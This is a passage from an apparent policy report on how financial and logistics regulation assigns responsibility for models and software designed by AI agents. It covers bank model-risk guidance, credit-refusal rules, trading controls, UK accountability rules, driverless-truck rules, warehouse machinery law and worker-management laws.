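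*Outcomes analysis* compares the model's estimates with what happened. Suppose a credit model gives each of 5,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default within a year. The bank should expect about 100 defaults. If defaults were independent, chance would usually keep the total within about 20 of that, so 160 would be a strong sign of error. But borrowers tend to default together when the economy weakens, so the validator has to work out whether the model or the economy caused the extra defaults. The data are also incomplete, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

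*Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. A model the bank developed using data from branch applicants may do badly once most customers apply through an app.

The people who do this work must be able to mount an *effective challenge*. They need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get it changed. The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter described much the same combination as "incentives, competence, and influence". For example, a validator who doubts the house-moving variable would question the developer, build a second model without the variable and compare the results. If the variable proved unjustified, the validator could hold up approval until the developer removed it. The challenge is not effective if the head of lending can overrule the validator to meet a launch date.

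Much of this also applies to models from outside vendors. A vendor may keep its code, data or method secret, but under the guidance the bank should still understand the model's design and check its performance. With an AI-built model, by contrast, a bank can own all the code and data but have nobody who can explain why the model is designed the way it is.

### Guidance that banks may decline to follow

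The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". This was a deliberate change. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 letter as if it were legally binding.

Under a footnote, the agencies can still act over violations of law, or over "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's summary adds the word "alone" to the statement that non-compliance will not bring criticism. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* gives the same interpretation, that criticism will come when weak risk management is linked to an unsafe practice or a breach of law.

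The strength of this backstop depends on what counts as unsafe or unsound. The OCC (2026) and the FDIC defined the term in a joint final rule issued on 27 August. Their October 2025 proposal had tied it mainly to practices likely to cause material harm to a bank's financial condition. Under a definition like that, a faulty model that turned away a few thousand good applicants might not qualify, because large banks can absorb bigger losses. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, arguing that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

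### Footnote 3 and the developer's judgment

In the third footnote of the guidance, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving," from its scope for that reason. Traditional statistical models and non-generative, non-agentic AI models remain in scope. For anything out of scope, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls.

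Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave the reasoning in a speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026). She said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technologies may need a different approach. This is a fair point about a chatbot, which produces text and not a default rate that a validator could check. But the footnote classifies systems by type and does not address what they make.

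Suppose a bank asks a coding agent to build a credit model. The agent picks the loans to learn from, tries several methods, and delivers an ordinary regression, a formula that weights each fact about an applicant and adds up the results. The guidance covers the regression because it is a traditional statistical model, but it doesn't cover the agent that designed it. The bank's validators would examine the formula as usual, and the bank would decide for itself how to control the agent.

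That arrangement can work if everything important about the design is visible in the finished model, but only some of it is. Suppose the agent tries 1,000 versions of the model and scores each on the same set of held-back loans. Even if all the versions were equally good, luck would make the best score look about three standard errors better than it should, assuming the scores vary independently. The distortion would be smaller in practice because real versions resemble one another. A validator who sees only the winning formula cannot estimate the distortion. They need to know how many versions the agent tried, or to test the model on loans the agent never saw. Human modellers cause the same problem on a smaller scale, because they get tired and try fewer versions.

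The guidance also assumes that a person develops the model, stating that the "developer's judgment influences the model's conceptual design and soundness". When an AI agent designs the model, it is unclear whose judgment this is. The analyst who typed the request may have chosen only the goal. The agent made the modelling choices, but the bank can't discipline it or rely on it to remember in two years why it dropped the loans from 2020. The manager who approved the model judged the result, perhaps knowing little about the alternatives.

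The most workable reading is that the judgment belongs to whoever at the bank accepts the design. A bank would then need someone who could defend each important choice to a validator, whether or not that person made it. The guidance does not expressly require this, but it favours naming the individuals responsible for development, validation and monitoring. The agent could write the documentation, but a fluent reason for dropping the 2020 loans is not evidence that the choice was right. To check, the validator can put the loans back and see what changes.

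In the guidance, the agencies also ask banks to consider risk across all their models together, including reliance on common assumptions, data or methods. This becomes more important when AI designs the models, because a flaw in how one system handles missing data could appear in the credit, fraud and early-repayment models it builds for a bank. If a second AI system reviewed those models and shared the flaw, the independence of its review would be doubtful.

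### The missing request for information

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, announced that the agencies planned to issue a public request for information "in the near future". It would cover model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. In June, The Daily Record (2026) still described the request as planned, and noted that such a request imposes no rules. The agencies do not appear to have published it by early December. CFPB's *Agencies Seek Wide Range of Views* (2021) announced a similar request, in which agencies asked how financial firms used AI for purposes such as fraud prevention and credit decisions.

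Meanwhile, banks have been moving ahead with AI. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC, which expects that banks may consider wider use of generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions". The American Banker opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers must sort out many of the concerns about agentic AI themselves.

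The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, filled part of the gap for the agency's own examiners by introducing a framework for examining banks' use of "super intelligence". The term comes from a recent executive order and covers what US law previously called artificial intelligence, so it does not imply that banks have superhuman systems. In the framework, the OCC (2026) discloses that it prepared the text with AI assistance and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it, so in the terms used for tools, AI's role was somewhere between suggesting and writing.

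The framework has 16 components, ranging from human approval and testing to vendor risk and recovery from failures. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes several that concern accountability. A bank may, but need not, identify an accountable executive and an owner for each use of AI, keep a complete inventory, and reassess a use after a material change. The framework sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported.

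The central idea of the OCC's framework is that risk depends more on the consequences of failure, the authority a bank hands over and the degree of human oversight than on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent allowed to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. This is sensible for AI that a bank uses directly, but it could mislead an examiner about AI that designs the bank's tools. A coding agent that writes a credit model never deals with customers or handles payments, so an examiner might treat it as a drafting assistant, even though the model it writes could decide 100,000 loan applications. To classify the agent properly, the examiner would have to trace the consequences through the finished model, which the framework allows but does not require.

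State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general want Congress to go further, whereas federal agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

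### Reasons for refusing credit

A US lender that refuses a credit application must be able to explain why, however it built its model. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally require the lender to notify the applicant within 30 days and either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The reasons must be the principal ones and must describe factors the lender actually considered.

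The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways to find those reasons in a scoring model. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for use of existing credit, where those people averaged 45, and 30 points for length of credit history, where they averaged 40. The applicant fell short by 25 points on the first factor and 10 on the second, so the lender would list heavy use of existing credit first and short credit history second. With more complicated models, lenders use statistical methods that estimate how much each input changed the score, and different methods can rank the reasons differently.

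The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a 2022 circular that a lender cannot excuse itself on the grounds that its algorithm is too complex to explain. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the lender's duty rests on the statute and the regulation rather than on any circular.

An AI-designed regression could satisfy the duty easily, since anyone can read the points it assigns. But the applicant receives an account of only one decision. Under the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" would be a lawful reason even if nobody at the bank knew why the agent had put it in the model. The duty limits a bank to designs from which it can extract true reasons, but it doesn't require anybody to understand the design.

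### Trading, where the limits sit outside the algorithm

A bad credit model loses money over months or years, but a trading algorithm can lose it before anyone works out what has gone wrong, so regulators have relied more on hard limits and off switches for trading.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in 2010. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, with narrow exceptions. It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

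The failure of Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, shows what can happen when changes to trading software aren't checked. The SEC reconstructed the failure in an order of October 2013. Knight's order router still contained a function called Power Peg that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 its engineers wrote new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch, and reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and no second person checked the work.

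On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server received orders carrying the reused flag, started Power Peg and kept buying and selling because it received no signal that the orders were complete. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

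In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, needed a rescue by investors within days, and merged with a competitor the next year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule, and charged no individual in that order. The SEC also found the chief executive's certification inadequate because it described Knight's processes without certifying that the controls complied with the rule.

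People designed everything that failed at Knight, so the case is not evidence that human design is safe. A careful coding agent might have noticed the dead function or the reused flag. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. A working limit would have contained the loss without anyone needing to understand the router, whatever was wrong with the code and whether a person or an AI had written it.

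European rules focus more on design. Under a 2017 regulation that supplements the EU's main law on securities markets, a firm must test a trading algorithm before deployment and keep the test environment separate from the live one. It must limit what the algorithm can trade at first. It also needs a *kill switch* to immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders, and it must know which algorithm and which trader or desk each order came from. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for it.

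Two of the European duties would directly restrict automated design. A person designated by senior management must authorise each deployment and substantial update, so an AI system that designs algorithms could not substantially rewrite a live trading algorithm by itself. The firm's compliance staff must understand, at least in general terms, how its algorithms work, and must stay in contact with people inside the firm who know them in technical detail. If AI wrote the algorithm, the firm would have to make sure it had such people.

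In the US, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, has since 2017 required the person primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying a share-trading algorithm to register and pass an exam. FINRA wrote this rule for human designers. A firm that uses an AI agent to design an algorithm would presumably have to register the person who directs the agent, even if that person understands little of the design.

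### Senior managers in Britain

Britain goes furthest in making individuals responsible. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016, after a parliamentary commission found that bankers had escaped blame for failures in the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or saying that decisions were made collectively. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. The two regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England.

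To find a senior manager guilty when the firm breaks a rule, the regulator must show that the breach happened in an area the manager was responsible for, and that the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position "could reasonably be expected to take" to prevent or stop it. An earlier version of this rule would have made managers prove their innocence, but Parliament dropped that requirement before it took effect. The regulators consider what the manager knew or should have known, whether they asked for expert advice when they needed it, and whether they had good grounds to trust the people they delegated to. They are supposed to judge this by the circumstances at the time, without hindsight.

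The case of Carlos Abarca shows what these steps can mean for technology. Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. Customers lost access to their accounts, and TSB did not return to normal until December. A sister company had built and run the platform with help from dozens of other suppliers. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed this arrangement properly. In particular, he had not made sure that the bank obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

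The regulator expected Abarca to test the supplier's assurances as an informed customer, not to read its code. A senior manager who relies on an AI system to design tools could be treated in much the same way. The manager's defence would look weak if it rested on the system's own test report, and better if independent staff had repeated the important tests. No British case has yet settled what is reasonable when no person wrote the tool.

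Since 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has asked the banks with the most advanced internal models to give a senior manager overall responsibility for model risk. Its definition of a model also covers non-numerical outputs and makes no exception for generative AI. A US supervisor would expect clear roles but lacks the PRA's power to approve the person who holds them.

The FCA has said that it does not plan extra rules for AI and will rely on existing ones, including this regime. In 2022, British regulators asked whether firms should have a senior manager specifically for AI, and most respondents thought it unnecessary. In a Bank of England and FCA survey published in November 2024, 84% of firms using AI reported that someone was accountable for their AI framework, but 46% had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, often because it came from outside suppliers. The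 figures are old for this field, but they suggest that naming an accountable person is much easier than making sure someone understands the tool.

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that risked serious harm to consumers and the financial system. It recommended AI-focused stress tests and asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on who in a firm is accountable for harm done through AI and how much assurance senior managers should obtain. That month, the FCA opened a review of AI's longer-term effects on retail finance. Financial stability has since become a more urgent concern. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were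 pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, while US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

### Singapore's wider definition

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's whole financial sector, proposed guidelines on AI risk management that differ in scope from the US agencies' approach. They would apply to all financial institutions and expressly include generative AI and AI agents. Boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk. Each firm would identify where it uses AI, keep an inventory, and rate each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. The firm would then match its controls over data, testing, human oversight, suppliers, monitoring and changes to that rating.

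The guidelines would not be binding law, though the authority considers compliance with its guidelines when it assesses a firm. For automated design, the most useful part is the inventory. A bank that used an agent to build its credit model would probably have to list both the agent and the model, and rate how much it relied on the agent's work. If the supplier replaced the agent's underlying AI model, the bank would have a reason to ask whether the next credit model would be as good as the last. Under SR 26-2, the bank would have to think of that question itself.

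## Who answers for automated tools in logistics?

Logistics has no counterpart to the FDA or a bank supervisor. A parcel may travel by warehouse vehicle, driverless truck and courier's bicycle. One authority oversees the safety of the warehouse vehicle, another oversees the truck, and a third may protect the courier's working conditions. The software that plans the journey usually needs no approval from any of them. Who has to answer for a tool, if anyone does, depends largely on whether it drives a vehicle, controls a machine or manages people.

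### The UN rules on automated driving

The most detailed new rules are for self-driving vehicles. In June 2026 the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose standards apply well beyond Europe, adopted two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where authorities approve each vehicle type before it goes on sale. It covers goods vehicles from vans to the heaviest trucks, though UNECE's experts think delivery robots may need their own category, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

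Both texts apply to an *automated driving system*, the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving. Each system has an *operational design domain*, meaning the conditions its maker designed it for. A freight truck's domain might be certain motorways in dry weather.

Neither text binds truck makers yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. The global regulation needs national laws to give it force. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), each country should start adopting some or all of it, or explain in writing why it cannot. China has already published a mandatory standard, which will apply to new types of vehicle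 from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

One of the drafting group's chairs told the forum that the rules depend less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on how a company manages safety, makes the case for it and reports problems (session report, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs). A company developing a driverless truck would first need a *safety management system*, an organised way to find and control risks from the first design until the last truck leaves service. An authority would audit this system.

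The company would then write a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as the centre of the approach. One claim in it might be that the truck will not hit a vehicle that has stopped partly in the truck's lane. The company would need evidence that the truck detects the vehicle, predicts that it won't move and brakes in time.

Gardner (2026) explains in *UN automated driving regulation* that the evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads because no single method is enough. The company must also show that its simulator is credible. If the simulator shows a loaded truck stopping in 60 metres on a wet road when the real truck needs 90, a million successful simulated stops would prove very little. The authority can examine the simulator and the safety case, and may run its own tests.

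Once the trucks are on the road, the company must report critical events promptly and wider trends periodically. The trucks must also record safety data so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

### How good is a competent and careful driver?

An automated driving system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". Industry and consumer groups both doubt that anyone can measure this. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), representing carmakers and their suppliers, told NHTSA that the draft did not define the human baseline or how to show that a system matches it. Consumer Reports (2026) called the comparison insufficient without objective criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that would leave each manufacturer to explain how it applies the concept, with no method presumed better than another.

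It is hard to measure whether an automated driving system is as safe as human drivers because deaths are rare. If human driving causes *r* deaths per mile, the probability that an equally dangerous system drives *n* miles without a death is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. Using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a system would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

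Regulators can look for warning signs that are more common than deaths. The European Commission tested some of these signs on driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But the records came from human drivers, and a driverless truck may crash in ways that people don't.

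Kalra and Paddock's calculation also assumes that the driving system stays the same for all 275 million miles. If an AI rewrites the truck's software every month, the company has to argue that evidence from the old versions still applies to the new one. This is easy to argue when only a map has changed, but hard when the software uses a new method to predict what pedestrians will do.

The two groups disagree more sharply about who should check the safety case. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment, because without it the case could become an "unreviewed self-attestation" and the manufacturer alone would decide whether its vehicle was safe enough. The Alliance replies that US law makes the manufacturer fully responsible and gives NHTSA no power to approve vehicles in advance. It also doubts that any government has the expertise to assess a safety case in the depth the draft contemplated.

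The Alliance reasonably asks who is responsible if an independent reviewer approves a safety case and the vehicle then turns out to be dangerous. One answer is that the manufacturer stays responsible and the reviewer answers only for the quality of the review. Without some outside review, though, automated design would make Consumer Reports' worry more serious, because AI could write the safety case as easily as it could write a medical device's design file.

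### Changing the design of a driving system

An older UN rule, Regulation No. 156, covers software updates. A manufacturer needs a process for deciding whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval before sending the update to vehicles. The manufacturer must also keep records of the software versions and each update's purpose.

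UNECE's experts are working out how this applies to AI. A working document that GlobalAutoRegs summarises states that the safety systems in regulated vehicles do not learn while on the road. If a manufacturer retrains one, it must verify and validate the new version again and release it as a controlled update. On that reading, a designing system could write a truck's new software, but each later revision would have to be checked before it went into service. This is stricter than FDA's change plans, which can allow automatic updates of kinds that the agency has approved in advance.

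The working document lists creating regulated systems as one of the industry's three uses of AI, so the experts know about automated design. Yet the UN rules require much closer scrutiny of software tools that produce evidence than of those that produce code. According to the Alliance, the draft's simulation requirements covered even the qualifications of individual employees who work on the simulator, which it considered too prescriptive. A manufacturer could face detailed questions about the people who run a simulator and few about the AI system that wrote the braking software, although carmakers have separate engineering standards for judging such tools.

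EU rules may cover the AI supplier in another way. The EU has had its own approval rules for automated driving systems since 2022, and an amendment by the European Commission (2026) requires a manufacturer to make arrangements that extend its safety management to "any organization involved in the development" of the system. It is unclear whether that includes a company that supplies a general-purpose coding agent. If it does, the truck maker would need an arrangement under which the AI company met safety duties for one customer in one industry, and the AI company might well refuse. The Alliance says manufacturers already struggle to see what happens several levels down their supply chains.

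Some driving systems are also becoming harder to explain, whoever designs them. In October, Japan asked the drafting group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model turns camera images into driving decisions (GlobalAutoRegs). Japan warned that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a model's behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. Another UNECE group is drafting text on managing AI risks in vehicles and has yet to decide whether to include human oversight and controllability. It was due to discuss this on 14 December (GlobalAutoRegs).

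### A named company in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is clearer than the UN rules about who answers for a vehicle's driving. Before the government authorises a vehicle to drive itself, a company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, as its *authorised self-driving entity*. The company, which can be the manufacturer or the software developer, must show that it is of good repute, has enough money and can meet its obligations.

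After authorisation, the company must continue to ensure that the vehicle drives safely and legally wherever it is allowed to drive itself. If an AI-written update made a truck brake too late, the company would be responsible even if none of its engineers had written any of it. The government can fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

The Act also requires a licensed operator for a truck with nobody on board who is ready to drive, and this operator would deal with matters such as breakdowns. The Act protects a person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself, but they remain responsible for other things, such as insurance. This protection is almost the opposite of Elish's moral crumple zone, because the law moves responsibility for driving from the nearest human to the company that can change the software.

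The Act also makes it a crime for the company to give the government false safety information, or to withhold safety information in some circumstances. The company must nominate an individual responsible for this information, who can also be prosecuted. A nominated person who passed on an AI-written safety report without checking it would be taking a considerable risk. Much of this is not yet in place because the government still has to write the detailed regulations. It has aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. Gardner expects Britain to use the UN rules for much of the technical approval.

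### Driverless trucks in the United States

No federal agency has to approve a driverless truck before it carries freight. The manufacturer certifies that the truck meets federal safety standards, which cover features such as brakes and lights. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) points out that these standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems. A truck that keeps its steering wheel and mirrors can meet them even if its software drives badly. States decide whether the truck may operate. Texas, where Aurora began hauling freight without a driver in 2025, passed a law that year requiring companies to get state authorisation for driverless commercial vehicles.

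Several companies may share responsibility for one automated truck, because one builds it, another develops the driving system and a third, the carrier, runs the freight business. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates carriers and holds them responsible for maintenance and safe operation, but many of its rules assume that there is a driver. One requires the driver of a stopped truck to put out warning triangles or similar devices within ten minutes. FMCSA refused Aurora an exemption in December 2024, Aurora sued, and in October 2025 the agency gave it a temporary waiver to use flashing lights on the cab instead.

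NHTSA's main power is the recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect, whether in software or in a brake, must notify the agency within five working days and fix it free of charge. In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, while another vehicle was towing it backwards at an odd angle. Waymo's software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. The company finished updating its cars on 12 January 2024 and filed the recall, covering 444 vehicles, in February.

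By the time of that recall, no car still needed the repair. The recall created a public record of the defect and its remedy, and gave the regulator a reason to ask questions. In its recall report, a manufacturer must describe the defect and the main events that led to its discovery, but need not say who or what designed the faulty software. If AI lets manufacturers fix faults within a few hours, regulators may increasingly learn of defects after they have been fixed. A rushed fix could also introduce a new fault.

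Federal policy is moving slowly. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, possibly with chapters on safety cases and safety management, and will take comments until at least July 2027. It also wants to renew its requirement that companies report certain crashes, but with less paperwork (NHTSA). Consumer Reports would prefer fuller reports that include miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

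### Warehouse robots and vehicles

In the EU, a warehouse vehicle that never leaves the building counts as a machine, and its manufacturer normally certifies it. Under the Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from 20 January 2027, the manufacturer assesses the risks, applies the safety requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. For most warehouse vehicles, no outside body has to check this work.

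One exception is that an independent notified body must assess safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. This might include a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops the vehicle, though the wording leaves some doubt about systems that stop learning before sale. If a coding agent wrote a program that did the same job with fixed rules and a laser scanner, the manufacturer could assess it without a notified body. Like FDA's draft guidance on AI devices, the regulation addresses AI inside the product but not AI used to design it.

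The regulation helps investigators find out what changed. The control system must log each version of the safety software loaded after sale and keep that record for five years after the upload. An authority with good reason can also ask for the safety software's source code or programming logic. A machine's owner could use the log to find out which version was running when someone was hurt, but neither the log nor the code explains the reasons for the design.

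Responsibility can also pass to the owner, because anyone who makes a *substantial modification* to a machine legally becomes its manufacturer, at least for the part affected, and must certify it again. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change, made after the machine has gone on sale or into service, that the original manufacturer did not plan for and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

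Suppose a warehouse company asks a coding agent to speed up its vehicles from 1.2 to 2 metres per second. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it becomes about 2.8 times as long. If the scanners' range is too short for that distance, and the company has to add new ones and connect them to the emergency brake, the modification is probably substantial. The company would then have the duties of a manufacturer, including producing technical documentation for a change that an agent designed.

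Now suppose the agent leaves the vehicles alone and rewrites the scheduler. The new version saves time by sending vehicles down an aisle where workers pick goods by hand. This raises the risk of a collision, but the vehicles' speed, brakes and scanners stay the same. The change probably isn't substantial, because it requires no new protective device. EU law would still require the warehouse, as an employer, to assess risks to its workers and keep the assessment up to date. But the warehouse can't assess a new traffic pattern it doesn't know about, and if AI revises the scheduler while it is in use, the pattern might change several times a week.

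Another gap is that a change planned by the manufacturer does not count as a substantial modification, on the theory that the original risk assessment covered it. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, except that for most machines no regulator sees the plan.

US law has no equivalent certificate for warehouse robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) holds employers responsible for safe workplaces, and manufacturers mostly follow voluntary standards. OSHA's long-standing rule on forklifts and similar trucks is stricter than the EU's test in one respect, because users need the manufacturer's written approval for any modification that affects capacity or safe operation, even if it requires no new protective device. It is unclear whether rewriting a separate scheduling program would count as modifying the truck.

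### Aircraft and drones

Aviation regulators look further into the design process. For the most critical aircraft software, developers have to trace code to requirements and show how thoroughly their tests exercised it, which is difficult with a neural network because its behaviour comes from training data. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed guidance on trustworthy AI, beginning with systems that assist people or work alongside them. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in operation. For drones, the operator is mainly responsible. In the EU, a company generally has to assess the risks and get permission from a national authority for riskier flights, including most deliveries out of the pilot's sight. A US rule proposed in August 2025 would make the company, more than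 an individual pilot, responsible for such flights and let manufacturers declare that their drones meet accepted standards. Under either approach, an operator could use AI to design routes but would have to keep flights within the limits of its permission.

### Programs that manage workers

When a program assigns work to people, labour law may require a human to review the program's decisions. The strongest example is the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. It applies to companies that organise work through an app or website, such as food delivery firms, and many of its protections cover self-employed couriers as well as employees.

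If an app calculates that a courier is too slow, the directive requires a human to decide whether to cut off the courier's account. The company must give written reasons for a cutoff by the day it takes effect. The courier can ask for a review and should get a reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the company must correct it or pay compensation. The people who oversee the system need the competence, training and authority to override it, and the company may not punish them for doing so. Requiring that they be able to override the system is close to Cockburn's test of whether a person can actually change the outcome.

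The directive also covers the effects of the whole system. At least every two years, the company must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, with their representatives taking part. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must change the system or stop using it. It must also tell workers the main factors the system considers, and inform and consult their representatives before substantial changes to its use. A delivery company that let AI redesign its dispatch program would therefore have to recognise a substantial change before putting it into service, which is more than the law requires for most scheduling software. This is harder when the changes are small, because fifty of them, none substantial alone, could leave couriers with a very different job.

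Several US states have passed laws on the quotas that warehouses set for their workers. California's was the first, taking effect in 2022, and New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon followed. California's law requires large employers to give workers a written description of each quota and the possible consequences of missing it. A quota may not prevent workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety laws. Workers who think a quota does so can ask for 90 days of data on their own speed.

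These laws depend on somebody being able to state the quota. In 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million after finding that it had not given workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon contested the fine and said it had no fixed quotas, because it judged workers partly by comparing them with their colleagues. An AI-designed system could make such disputes harder to settle. If a program continually adjusts each worker's tasks and flags anyone who falls behind its prediction, a manager may be unable to write down the target. The simplest remedy is to forbid employers from penalising workers for missing a target that the employer cannot state, which seems close to the intent of California's existing law.

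### When AI rewrites a routing program

Most routing and scheduling programs aren't covered by any of these laws. For example, a transport planner at a freight company with 40 trucks and human drivers might ask a coding agent to rewrite the routing program to save fuel and time, then check that the first week's routes look sensible. The trucks haven't changed, so vehicle regulators have nothing to approve. The program isn't a machine, so machinery law doesn't apply. The drivers are ordinary employees, so the Platform Work Directive doesn't apply either.

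Some laws limit what the program may produce. US carriers may not schedule a run that would force a driver to break the speed limit. A schedule that allows four and a half hours for 300 miles of road with a limit of 65 miles per hour breaks this rule, because the driver would need to average almost 67. EU law also limits drivers' hours. A transport company must organise work so that its drivers can take their required breaks and rest, and companies that agree delivery times with it must respect those limits.

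Australian law goes further in most of the country, where the Heavy Vehicle National Law gives safety duties to everyone in the "chain of responsibility" for a truck. This expressly includes the person or company that schedules its journeys or its driver's working hours. Each must do what is reasonably practicable to keep the transport safe, and executives must exercise due diligence to see that their company does. A carrier could not easily avoid this duty by saying that software made the schedule, although the law does not specify how much testing rewritten scheduling software needs.

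All of these laws apply to the schedule and leave the program's design to the company. Nobody has to validate the new version before use, keep the old one for comparison or record why the agent changed the way it estimates loading times. If the estimates are ten minutes too short at each of eight stops, drivers fall 80 minutes behind each day. They may make up the time by driving faster or skipping breaks, and an inspector who stops one of them will notice the fatigue or speeding before the program's fault. The driver is then in the moral crumple zone, blamed for the program's error, unless the inspector asks for the schedules of the other 39 trucks.

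The law covers even less when a schedule does harm without breaking a rule. The new program might save fuel by moving a rural pharmacy from the first delivery of the day to the last, leaving a patient without medicine until evening. The pharmacy can complain, or bring a claim if its contract promises a delivery time. Otherwise, nobody at the freight company has a specific duty to find out why the program made the change.

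## What do general laws on AI and product liability add?

The sector rules leave gaps, most obviously for the software that plans freight and schedules work, and general laws could fill some of them. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on those who supply and use AI systems, whether or not anyone has been hurt, and the Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation. The United States has no federal equivalent of either and relies mainly on state law, especially negligence law.

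### Providers, deployers and overseers

The AI Act divides most duties between two roles. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority in its work. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both.

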